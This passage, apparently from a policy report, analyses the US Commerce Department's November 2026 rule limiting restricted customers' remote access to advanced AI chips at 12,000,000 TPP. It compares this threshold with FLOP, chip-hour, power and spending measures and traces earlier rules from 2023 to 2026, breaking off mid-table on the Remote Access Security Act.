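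A definition based on "new or changed weights" is both too broad and too narrow. The Olmo 3 team improved its 32-billion-weight model by merging the weights from two separate training runs, which takes almost no computation. The merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on mathematics than the two originals. Developers also round weights to fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory, which changes nearly every weight without any training. A minimum amount of computation would exclude such cases, but the regulator would then have to decide whether to count the computation used for generation in reinforcement learning. At the ratio reported for INTELLECT-2, leaving it out would omit more than four fifths of the total. No definition based on weights would cover a rental used only to generate training data or host research agents.

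Limiting capacity avoids these questions because the provider knows how many chips it has rented out and doesn't have to establish how they are being used. It also matches how the United States treats chip sales, where a restricted customer needs a licence to buy an H100 whether it plans to train models or run them. BIS (2026) described the November rule as bringing remote access closer to "existing controls on the physical shipment of sensitive American technology".

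The drawback is that the rule covers large inference businesses as well as model developers. The exemption for recommender systems already makes purpose matter again in a rule otherwise based on the number of chips, and other industries will probably ask for similar exemptions.

For rented servers, capacity is the better test, because the provider does not control the software and one rental can include every activity described here. As reinforcement learning grows, an exemption for inference would also cover more and more of the work of building a model. A test based on weights works better for managed fine-tuning and for models trained to order, because the provider runs the training and knows what it has made and who will receive it.

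## What a threshold can measure: operations, capacity, share, money or purpose

A regulator that limits capacity still has to choose a unit and a number. BIS chose 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), computing power on that scale allows "training or running" of advanced models. BIS did not convert the figure into chips or days, which would have shown that it is very little for training an advanced model but a useful amount for running one.

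### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The limit allows a customer to rent up to 757 H100s, which total 11,984,824 TPP. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the largest practical rental is 94 servers, or 752 chips. The limit allows fewer chips of newer, more powerful models. National Law Review (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 TPP, which allows 333 chips. Four GB200 NVL72 racks, with 72 B200s each, total 10,368,000 TPP, and a fifth would exceed the limit.

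The TPP figure converts into a training run as follows:

1. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
2. At 40 percent utilisation, the useful speed is 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second.
3. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day rental yields about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
4. At the same speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 33 million seconds, or 386 days, and 10^26 FLOP takes about ten and a half years.

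The 40 percent is slightly more favorable to the customer than the 35 percent assumed for the rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia. At 35 percent, each of these times would be a seventh longer. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest so far by unofficial estimates, would take more than a century.

DeepSeek-V3 is closer to what such a rental could manage. Its final run took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Divided among 757 chips, that is 3,686 hours each, or about 154 days. (At 40 percent utilisation it would be nearer 127 days, but DeepSeek's chips achieved only about 33 percent.)

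The same chips can do much more when used for inference. DeepSeek's 1,814 chips generated 168 billion tokens in one day in February 2025, or about 93 million per chip. At that rate, 757 chips would generate 70 billion tokens a day and process about 254 billion input tokens. That output is enough for 70 million answers of 1,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's newer models need fewer operations per token.

The number therefore fits running a model much better than training one, the other activity BIS named. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says the limit amounts to a very small cluster but is low enough to catch large inference deployments. Its estimate of the computing power China can use for frontier training counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

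The rentals and clusters that companies or journalists have described fall on both sides of the line:

| Rental or cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Call Center Doctors, four H200s | 63,000 | 0.005 |
| DaoCloud, 24 B300s | 1.3 million | 0.1 |
| SmolLM3 training, 384 H100s | 6.1 million | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek's service in February 2025, 1,814 H800s | 28.7 million | 2.4 |
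| DeepSeek-V3 training, 2,048 H800s | 32.4 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, 2,304 B200s | 82.9 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance's plan in Malaysia, 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The smallest of the three overseas rentals by Chinese companies is 6.9 times the limit, so BIS could have set the limit at 50 million TPP and still covered all three. But newspapers tend to report big deals, and there may be many smaller ones that a higher limit would have let through.

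The low limit also makes it hard to replace a large rental with small ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough for frontier work. Replacing that capacity with rentals just under the limit would take nearly 1,600 of them.

### What each measure catches, and who can observe it

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Who can observe it |
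|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP of a run | Large models, on any hardware | Inference and most research | The developer, and roughly the provider |
| Aggregate TPP | Large rentals for any use | Small rentals that last for years | The provider, from its own inventory |
| Chip-hours | Long rentals as well as large ones | Heavy use before the total builds up | The provider, from its bills |
| Share of a facility | Data centres built for one customer | Big rentals in much bigger buildings | The data-centre operator |
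| Electrical power | Large sites | Who the tenants are | The operator, the utility and outside analysts |
| Spending | Large contracts | Cheap or subsidised computing | Both parties and their auditors |
| Stated purpose | Uses the customer admits to | False statements and later changes | The customer |

Total FLOP is a suitable threshold for laws about models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26. Legislators must decide which operations count. The EU counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data together, which avoids some of the problems with reinforcement learning.

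FLOP is a poor unit for an export rule. A chip seller has to decide at shipment whether it needs a licence, months before any training run begins, and it cannot know how long the eventual user will train. Counting only the final run's FLOP also leaves out the earlier experiments, which can use more compute than the run itself.

Aggregate TPP is much easier to establish, since a provider knows which chips it has and can look up their ratings. But two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80 and reads from it about 43 percent faster, so it can generate text considerably faster. The B300's rating is 50 percent higher than the B200's because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for inference. At 8 bits the two run at about the same speed. A restricted customer training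 on B300s therefore gets about a third less training speed than one using B200s under the same TPP limit.

A chip-hour limit would count how long chips run as well as how many there are. A cluster of 757 H100s running for 90 days and one of 8,192 H100s running for eight days both use about 1.6 million chip-hours and could perform roughly the same amount of training. BIS's limit stops only the larger cluster. A cumulative limit would treat them alike, but a provider would learn that a customer had crossed it only after most of the computing was done. The rule would also need to set a period after which the count starts again and weight each hour by the chip's TPP.

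Chip-hours and FLOP also give different measures of inference. The two-operations rule, applied to V3's 37 billion active weights, implies that DeepSeek's servers performed about 3.2 × 10^22 operations on the day it described, a fifth of what the chips could have done at peak. A FLOP count would make that service look smaller than a training run that occupied the same chips.

A share test asks how much of a data centre one group of customers uses. According to National Law Review, BIS now reads its 2023 rule as applying when restricted customers are a facility's main users, and puts the line at 50 percent. In a building with 10,000 H100s, a restricted customer could rent 4,900 and stay below half, though those chips would total 6.5 times 12,000,000 TPP. In a room with 16 chips, it would cross the line by renting nine. An operator can also lower the share by filling another hall with other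 customers' servers.

The share test is still useful against an operator that builds a site mainly for one restricted company. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Revenue is not the same as computing power, but outsiders can find that kind of dependence in company accounts. BIS applies the share test alongside the absolute limit, which is sensible because each covers cases the other misses.

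Electrical power is the easiest measure to check from outside, because satellite images show a large site's substation and cooling equipment. But it is an imprecise measure of computing capacity, because some chips do more computing per watt than others. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts once its server, network and cooling are included, so 12,000,000 TPP takes about a megawatt. With B200s it takes about 0.7. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk. That could power about 49,000 H100s, which is 64 times the limit, or 33,000 B200s, which is 99 times the limit. Someone who measured the power would still not know which companies were using the chips.

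A threshold set in money is attractive because contracts record spending and auditors check it. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour each, 757 H100s cost $3.3 million for 90 days or $13 million for a year. But The Call Center Doctors paid about $4.60 an hour for each H200, so a spending limit would have given them less than half as much computing as a customer paying $2. A company that rents from its own affiliate can set almost any price. As prices fall, a fixed spending limit also allows more computing every year. California uses revenue instead, reserving its law's heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million a year. That selects companies that can afford to comply, but revenue is a poor measure of how much computing they use.

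Purpose is the closest measure to what a government cares about, but it is the hardest to verify. BIS relies on it in one place, the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which it says do not pose the same threat to national security. ChinaTalk points out that BIS alone decides how to interpret and verify the exemption. Chris McGuire said on its podcast that a broad reading could create a huge loophole.

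The exemption looks less alarming if BIS applies it chip by chip. If ByteDance showed that 90 percent of its planned 36,000 B200s only ranked videos, the other 3,600 would still have almost 11 times the permitted TPP. To get under the limit, it would have to claim the exemption for more than 99 percent of the 36,000 chips. The danger is that BIS might accept a claim about a whole site, since the same chips could rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight.

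### Other published figures in the same unit

| Published figure | What it applied to | Aggregate TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (November 2026) | Restricted customers' remote access | 12 million | 757 |
| 26,900,000 TPP (January 2025) | One customer's purchases in a year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| 10^25 FLOP, reached in 100 days | A model in EU law | 46 million | 2,900 |
| 10 megawatts (May 2025) | A data centre needing closer scrutiny | 113 to 173 million | 7,100 to 10,900 |
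| 10^26 FLOP, reached in 100 days | A model in Californian law | 463 million | 29,000 |
| 10^20 operations a second (October 2023) | A cluster its owner had to report | 1.6 billion | 101,000 |

The FLOP rows assume 40 percent utilisation. The last row comes from Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The figure of 26,900,000 TPP comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which SemiAnalysis describes as sorting countries into three tiers and capping chip purchases. A customer could buy that amount each year without a licence. This is about twice the November limit, but it applies to yearly purchases, which accumulate. After three years a buyer would own 5,100 H100s with about 81 million TPP, while a tenant under the November rule stays at 12 million however long it rents. The older allowance was also for ordinary buyers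 outside the embargoed countries, whereas the new limit applies to the companies that the United States is trying to hold back.

The number of chips that 10 megawatts can power depends on the hardware. At 1.4 kilowatts each, a site could run about 7,100 H100s. A GB200 NVL72 rack takes roughly 150 kilowatts with cooling, so the same site could run about 67 racks, which hold 4,800 B200s. These estimates are 9 and 14 times the November limit, respectively. National Law Review notes that BIS had used the 10-megawatt figure to direct exporters' attention to larger data centres. The figure was never a limit, and an exporter that relied on it alone would have overlooked a site with several thousand H100s rented to Chinese companies.

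### Time, customers and linked sites

The November limit has no time period. Read literally, it would cover a restricted customer that held 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one that held 700 for five years. Chinese companies sign contracts that long in Southeast Asia. A customer at the limit, running its chips at 40 percent utilisation for five years, would use 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

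Permanent access to a small cluster is less of a gap in a capacity threshold than it seems. Training computation for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a developer that spends a year on a 10^25 FLOP run finishes with a model that was already behind when the run began. A small cluster also slows research, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they design the next. Permanent access matters more for inference, where each day's answers are useful that day.

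Jones Day describes the trigger as accessible computing power, which implies that a customer with 800 reserved chips is over the limit even if half of them sit idle. Customers who rent by the hour have no fixed reservation, so a provider would probably have to look at the quota, the maximum number of chips it lets an account run at once. A quota can be far higher than a customer's normal use.

It is less clear whose access counts. In the opening pages of its rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a restricted country and in another to "companies". National Law Review summarises the limit in the singular and other law firms in the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 80 H100s in the same building, each would use about a tenth of the limit if counted separately, but they would exceed it if counted together.

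Pooling tenants' chips fits the purpose of the chip controls, since 50 tenants with 700 H100s each would otherwise have 35,000 chips between them without a licence. But a small company could then need a licence because of other tenants it knows nothing about. Counting per customer avoids that unfairness but gives customers a reason to split into several tenants, so a regulator would have to count all subsidiaries of the same ultimate parent together.

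Adding up capacity across sites raises a similar problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ordinary cloud companies run their regions this way. A company that rented a restricted customer 100 H100s in each of eight cities could exceed the limit, and it could use its own records to check.

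The definition may work best against companies that are not trying to avoid it, since a customer can split a training run among unrelated providers so that each provider sees only a small rental. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the computing for restricted customers from everyone else's. Some operators could go further and serve those customers from several unconnected sites, each below the limit, which would hamper a large training run but hardly affect inference.

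### The debate over training-compute thresholds

Most of the research on thresholds concerns training FLOP, because laws about AI models use it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training computation correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that a developer can calculate it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They found no other measure as suitable for a first filter. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk and did not want regulators to choose safeguards based on FLOP alone. Under their proposal, a model above the threshold would prompt a notification and further testing, and the test results would help determine what the developer had to do.

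Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, was far more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models were outperforming older models many times their size, and developers were finding ways to improve models after pre-training with little extra computation. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining computation with other indicators of risk.

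Several later developments support Hooker's argument. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, matched GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Ord's argument about inference also supports Hooker's.

None of this refutes Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, since a first filter can tolerate some mistakes, but it does make a fixed number hard to defend as the only filter. If Epoch AI's projection is right and about 30 models pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, a threshold set there will cover many models that nobody considers leading and miss some very capable ones.

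A threshold in a rule about chips has less to measure than one in a rule about models. BIS only has to decide how much computing power restricted customers may rent, which TPP measures directly, and not which models are dangerous. But Hooker's objection still applies to BIS's reasons for limiting that amount. The agency lists better weapons, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation among the threats. Some of these require few chips, so a capacity limit high enough to allow ordinary business would not prevent them.

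### Keeping the number up to date

Improving technology can loosen or tighten a fixed limit. Better algorithms loosen it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a result that takes 757 H100s 386 days in 2026 would take the same chips 129 days in 2027 and 43 days in 2028.

As chips get better and cheaper, the same limit becomes tighter for ordinary customers. It allows 757 H100s but only 222 B300s, so the rule covers smaller rentals with each new generation. The limit also shrinks relative to what the leading companies use, and is already about 0.4 percent of the roughly 200,000-chip cluster that xAI used for Grok 4.

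Whether BIS should raise or lower the limit depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop restricted companies from reaching a particular dangerous capability, algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. If the aim is to preserve an American lead, which is how ChinaTalk measures the rule's success, BIS could let the limit grow somewhat and still keep the gap. Tying the limit fully to the frontier would be hard to accept politically, because at fivefold growth a year, 12 million TPP would become 60 million in 2027 and 300 million in 2028. That is about 19,000 H100s, enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in five months.

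A periodic review is more practical than an automatic formula, partly because the inputs are uncertain. The threefold and fivefold rates are averages over several years, and companies now disclose less about their training runs than they did when researchers first estimated those rates. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise.

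## How governments have drawn the line, from 2023 to November 2026

BIS's figure of 12,000,000 TPP is the first US limit on how much computing power restricted customers may use over a network. Earlier US rules and proposals were based, depending on the year, on who the chip was for, how large a training run was, or whether the finished model would help a military or an intelligence agency.

### October 2023: chips "for an entity" in China

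In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security based its chip controls on the company behind each purchase. The controls covered advanced chips "for an entity" that was a restricted customer and set no minimum quantity, so selling a single H100 to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary required a licence. But most companies believed that a Malaysian data centre that bought chips for itself could rent ten thousand of them to the same subsidiary without a licence.

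The wording allowed a stricter interpretation. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly state whether "for an entity" included delivering a chip's computing power as a service. BIS favoured the lenient interpretation in its reply to commenters that month.

### January 2024: reporting large training runs

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American IaaS providers report foreign customers who might be training very large models, as President Biden had called for three months earlier in Executive Order 14110. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Once a provider knew that a rental could produce a large model useful for malicious hacking, it would have had 15 days to report the rental. A report would not in itself have stopped the rental.

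The proposal left the department to publish a technical definition of such a model later, and the executive order supplied a provisional one until then. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre, with fast links and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. None of the overseas rentals by Chinese companies that journalists have described is that large, and DeepSeek-V3, which came out at the end of that year, took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations to train.

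The proposal also applied only to American providers, so a Malaysian-owned data centre would not have had to report anything. The department had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. An order Trump had signed in January 2021 still supported the identity checks, but the reporting duty had lost its legal basis.

### January 2025: training above 10^26 operations

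The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept the 10^26 threshold but used it to impose restrictions instead of reporting requirements. BIS put a new export control on the weights of advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. It also set conditions for data-centre operators that wanted approval to receive large numbers of chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

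Those conditions, as BIS published them, separated training from other uses more clearly than any other American rule has. Without permission, an approved operator could not train a model above the threshold, "in whole or in part", outside a list of close allies. It also could not rent out servers for such training to a customer headquartered outside those countries, wherever the servers were. The words "in part" would have covered a training run a customer split among several sites. API access and rented servers for inference were "not prohibited" unless BIS imposed equivalent restrictions inside the United States.

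Inference was still subject to some limits on users and uses. Operators had to ensure that their chips did not support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, unlawful surveillance or censorship. None of the conditions prevented anyone from publishing weights, and BIS controlled only closed-weight models, so a laboratory that planned to publish its model's weights could argue that the training limit did not apply to it.

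The weight control also affected rentals inside the United States. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS added a warning sign for American cloud companies that trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. Sending controlled weights from Virginia to Beijing would have counted as an export, even without any chips being shipped.

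The threshold was too high to affect most Chinese developers. A company with 2,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation would have needed four years to reach 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### May 2025: training for military or intelligence use

BIS replaced the rule for the time being with a policy statement about training. A supplier could need a licence to ship chips to a foreign cloud company if the supplier knew the company would use them to train a model for a restricted customer and the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company could need a licence to switch chips it already owned to such training, and an American could need one to help with it.

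This line had no size threshold and did not cover inference. It depended entirely on what the supplier or host knew about the finished model's purpose, which a host renting out bare servers had little chance of learning. Its most lasting part was the idea that putting an installed chip to a new use could itself be a transfer that needed a licence, which BIS used again in November 2026.

### January 2026: conditions on H200 sales to China

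On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. That includes AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, but not Nvidia's B200.

Applicants must meet several conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The sale must not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must have tested the product. The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures that include screening its own customers.

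The screening condition matters for remote access because a Chinese cloud company may rent its H200s to others. It makes the buyer responsible for checking its customers, so BIS depends on a company subject to Chinese law to do the screening. Under the policy, a Chinese company could also in principle get approval to own the class of chip that it now needs a licence to rent in quantity abroad. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case.

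### The November 2026 rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. It was unusual for BIS to say so, and WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all. The rule follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", but it covers the same chips as before.

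Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a transaction needs a licence when all of the following are true:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced chip, a server containing such chips, or related software or technology.
2. The item is going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. That data centre, alone or together with linked ones, provides or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
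4. The access is to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there.
5. The person making the transaction knows this or is aware that it is highly probable.

No licence exceptions apply. A supplier that cannot get enough information from a data centre about the centre's customers counts as knowing, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS can also notify a company directly that it needs a licence, even if the company had no knowledge.

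The rule's test counts access to computing power, whatever the customer does with it, although BIS wrote in the opening summary that the aim is to limit the training of advanced models and added running them in the background section.

**Linked data centres.** BIS counts data centres together if they are digitally linked, even without a dedicated cable between them. A cloud company that runs server pools in Johor and Jakarta under the same scheduling software should therefore expect BIS to count them together.

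**Indirect access.** A restricted company cannot avoid the limit by renting through somebody else. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract, and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. Under this test, the limit would still apply to the Chinese engineers' employer when it rented through the Malaysian company it set up in Kuala Lumpur, as long as the data centre or its supplier knew who was behind that company.

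**Changes of use.** Suppose a Malaysian operator imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, then rents them to a Beijing company in December 2026. The operator needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale adds that this applies to anyone who has the hardware, including an operator that did not import it. Since 19 November, a supplier that ships without a licence has also had to tell the recipient about this duty, according to National Law Review's section-by-section summary (2026).

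The exclusion for commercial recommender systems applies only to a tool whose sole purpose and sole use is choosing or ordering the goods, services or media that a business shows its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published instructions for the report exporters must file, and warns that these instructions may change.

Law firms differ on how broad the exclusion is. WilmerHale writes that it covers systems that generate new content, while Legal 500 writes that it covers systems incorporating generative models. A video app that uses a language model to choose clips but never shows users any generated text might qualify on WilmerHale's reading but would not on Legal 500's.

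A data centre that was already supplying restricted companies above the limit before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". This wording is unusual because the stated consequence is a restriction on the operator's future supplies, and the continued rental is not declared illegal. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator in Johor that keeps its existing tenant, buys no more chips and changes nothing else may not be making a transfer, but it would be taking a large risk if it ever wanted more American hardware.

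**Higher-risk countries.** BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need one if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The American exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence if its supplier files the reports, but it still needs one to rent chips to Chinese customers beyond that section's limit.

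### The 50 percent test and the dispute over the past

The 50 percent test comes from BIS's new reading of the 2023 control. WilmerHale reports that BIS now treats a chip as "for an entity" in China when that company buys it or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

BIS presents the test as a description of existing law, so it could treat rentals from before November 2026 as violations. It has told companies in that position they should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". The law firm Wiley goes further in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), writing that before this rule US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries.

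Wiley's account fits the record better. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions left cloud services outside its regulations, its October 2023 reply treated remote access as an unsolved problem, and the May 2025 statement covered only training for certain military purposes. A company that followed this guidance would have had little reason to think a commercial rental needed a licence. BIS's best counterargument is that none of the guidance dealt with a building whose chips an operator bought mainly for one Chinese tenant, a case where the word "for" does seem apt.

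Penalties grow with the value of the goods. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million for illegal shipments worth about $126 million. That was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. Bosch, which reported its own shipments to Huawei, agreed in June to a BIS penalty of about $36 million on $72 million of goods. Under the same limit, a seller of $100 million worth of servers could be fined up to $200 million.

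### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not left the country, and that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within a foreign country. Under the rule, a Beijing company therefore needs no licence to rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia, but it does need one to rent them in Malaysia.

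The 2024 proposal did the reverse, applying to American providers but not to a Malaysian-owned data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule covered part of both, because it restricted approved operators everywhere and controlled the export of model weights from the United States. BIS removed the weight control in November 2026, so a tenant in Virginia can also take its trained model to its home country without a licence under that control.

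BIS's reasons for limiting what Chinese companies can compute abroad also apply to what they can compute in the United States. American sites are somewhat less worrying because the government can use subpoenas and other powers on an American host, and providers may choose to refuse Chinese tenants, but neither sets a limit on capacity.

### Whether a hosted model counts as access

BIS measures access in TPP, a property of chips, and has not defined "remote access", so the wording of section 744.24 leaves open how the limit applies to a customer who only sends prompts to someone else's model.

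There is a reasonable argument that the 2026 rule applies to API queries. BIS covers both direct and indirect access, and computing power supplied "for" a restricted company as well as to it. When a data centre in Singapore answers a Shanghai company's prompts, its chips are doing work for that company. The AI Diffusion Rule expressly allowed API access, but the one notable exception WilmerHale finds in the 2026 rule is for recommender systems.

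The argument against it is stronger for ordinary pay-per-token use. The customer cannot direct the chips, and the provider cannot identify which chips the customer has access to, because many customers share each pass through the model. BIS would have to convert tokens into TPP, and the rule's test contains no method for that. Wiley also reads the rule as narrowing BIS's older position on hosted software without overturning it. An API customer with a dedicated endpoint is easier to classify, since the provider has reserved a known number of chips for that customer.

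A hosted model might also need a licence for a second reason. WilmerHale and Jones Day describe the rule as applying when a permitted customer uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. "Supply" could describe a company that runs a model on rented chips and sells API access to it, as well as a developer that hands over weights.

The choice can determine whether a company exceeds the limit. An Australian start-up might rent 1,000 H100s in Singapore to run a chatbot with a few dozen business subscribers in Shanghai. The start-up is far below the limit if BIS counts only the computing power those subscribers use, but above it if BIS counts the whole rental because the model reaches restricted companies. BIS probably did not intend to count the whole rental, which would restrict ordinary API sales far more than the AI Diffusion Rule did. It could settle this in a final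 rule by stating that supplying a model means delivering its weights or reserving chips to run it.

### Five customers under the 2025 and 2026 rules

The table compares the conditions of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, with those of the November 2026 rule. The last four customers are assumed to use a Malaysian data centre that BIS would have approved under the 2025 rule. Restricted companies are assumed to use less than half of its capacity, with no other restricted company renting there.

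| Customer | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company using an American model by API | Allowed | No licence if the servers are in the United States; unsettled for very heavy use of servers abroad |
| Chinese company serving its own model on 400 H100s | Allowed | No licence: about 6.3 million TPP |
| The same company on 2,000 H100s | Allowed | Licence: about 31.7 million TPP |
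| Chinese laboratory training on 2,000 H100s for 90 days | Allowed: about 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Licence: about 31.7 million TPP |
| Singapore company training a model for a Chinese client on 2,000 H100s for 90 days | Allowed: about 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Licence, if the host or its supplier knows who the model is for |

All five would have been lawful under the 2025 conditions if no user was a military or intelligence body. The training run is about a sixteenth of the size that would have needed permission, but would use nearly twice as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's final run.

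Under the November 2026 rule, the number of chips determines whether a customer needs a licence, and laboratories that train models are treated the same as companies that serve them. The main advantage for enforcement is that the host would not have to find out what its tenant is doing. Companies that only want to run a chatbot object mainly to this equal treatment, because they had explicit permission in 2025 and now have to apply for a licence.

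The 400-chip rental is less clearly outside the controls than the table suggests. If another restricted company rented 400 H100s in the same building and BIS counted the two rentals together, they would exceed the limit. If the building held only 700 chips, the original company would be using 57 percent of them and would fall under BIS's reading of the 2023 control. In both cases its own rental would be unchanged, and it might not know about the other rental or how many chips the building held.

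The Singapore company's result depends most on whether the host knows that the company has a Chinese client and will give that client the model. A check of the company's owners would turn up nothing, because it is not a restricted customer. If the company owned the chips instead of renting them, its supplier would need a licence under the new country requirement to ship them there, and the company would be responsible for any later change of use.

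Between May 2025 and November 2026, BIS's policy statement applied in place of the 2025 conditions. Under it, only the last two customers could have needed a licence, because the others were not training anything. Even those two would have needed one only if someone in the supply chain knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If all five customers moved to Virginia, none would need the licences in the right-hand column.

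### Whether BIS has the legal power

BIS calls the November control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal theory is based on the advanced chips, which stay under American jurisdiction after they leave the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control transfers of such goods within foreign countries, so if a change of use counts as a transfer, BIS can require a licence when an operator starts using its chips to serve a Chinese tenant.

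WilmerHale doubts that this describes everything the rule does. In the firm's view, BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies, even though it had told the cloud industry that such services were outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have added this power to the statute, and the firm infers that BIS thought it needed such a bill.

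That inference has some force but isn't conclusive, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have so that those powers are easier to defend in court. BIS's support for the bill does more to weaken its claim that the 2023 wording plainly covered rentals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Congress needed to pass a law about them.

The authority is probably strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for goods going to particular uses, and selling servers that the seller knows are going to a data centre for Chinese tenants resembles those cases. There is less precedent for controlling a change of use after delivery, but the May 2025 statement had already relied on the same idea. The authority is weakest when an operator continues an old rental without buying or changing anything, because there is no export or transfer for BIS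 to license.

A company challenging the rule would face a procedural obstacle, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency decisions. It could still argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers, perhaps as a defence in a penalty case. A court would then interpret the Act for itself, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

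### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access to controlled items, as it already controls their export, reexport and transfer. It would not prohibit anything itself, and BIS would still have to write the rules and choose the thresholds. Because the bill concerns access to a controlled item and not the item's movement, it could also cover chips in American data centres.

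The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first. The House text covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service. The standard definition of cloud computing includes finished applications as well as raw servers, so this wording could extend to a model API. By contrast, the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service.

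IAPS's proposal to add managed services for training or operating a model would put the bill between the two. The likely effects on the main kinds of service are:

| Service | House text | Senate text | Senate text with IAPS's addition |
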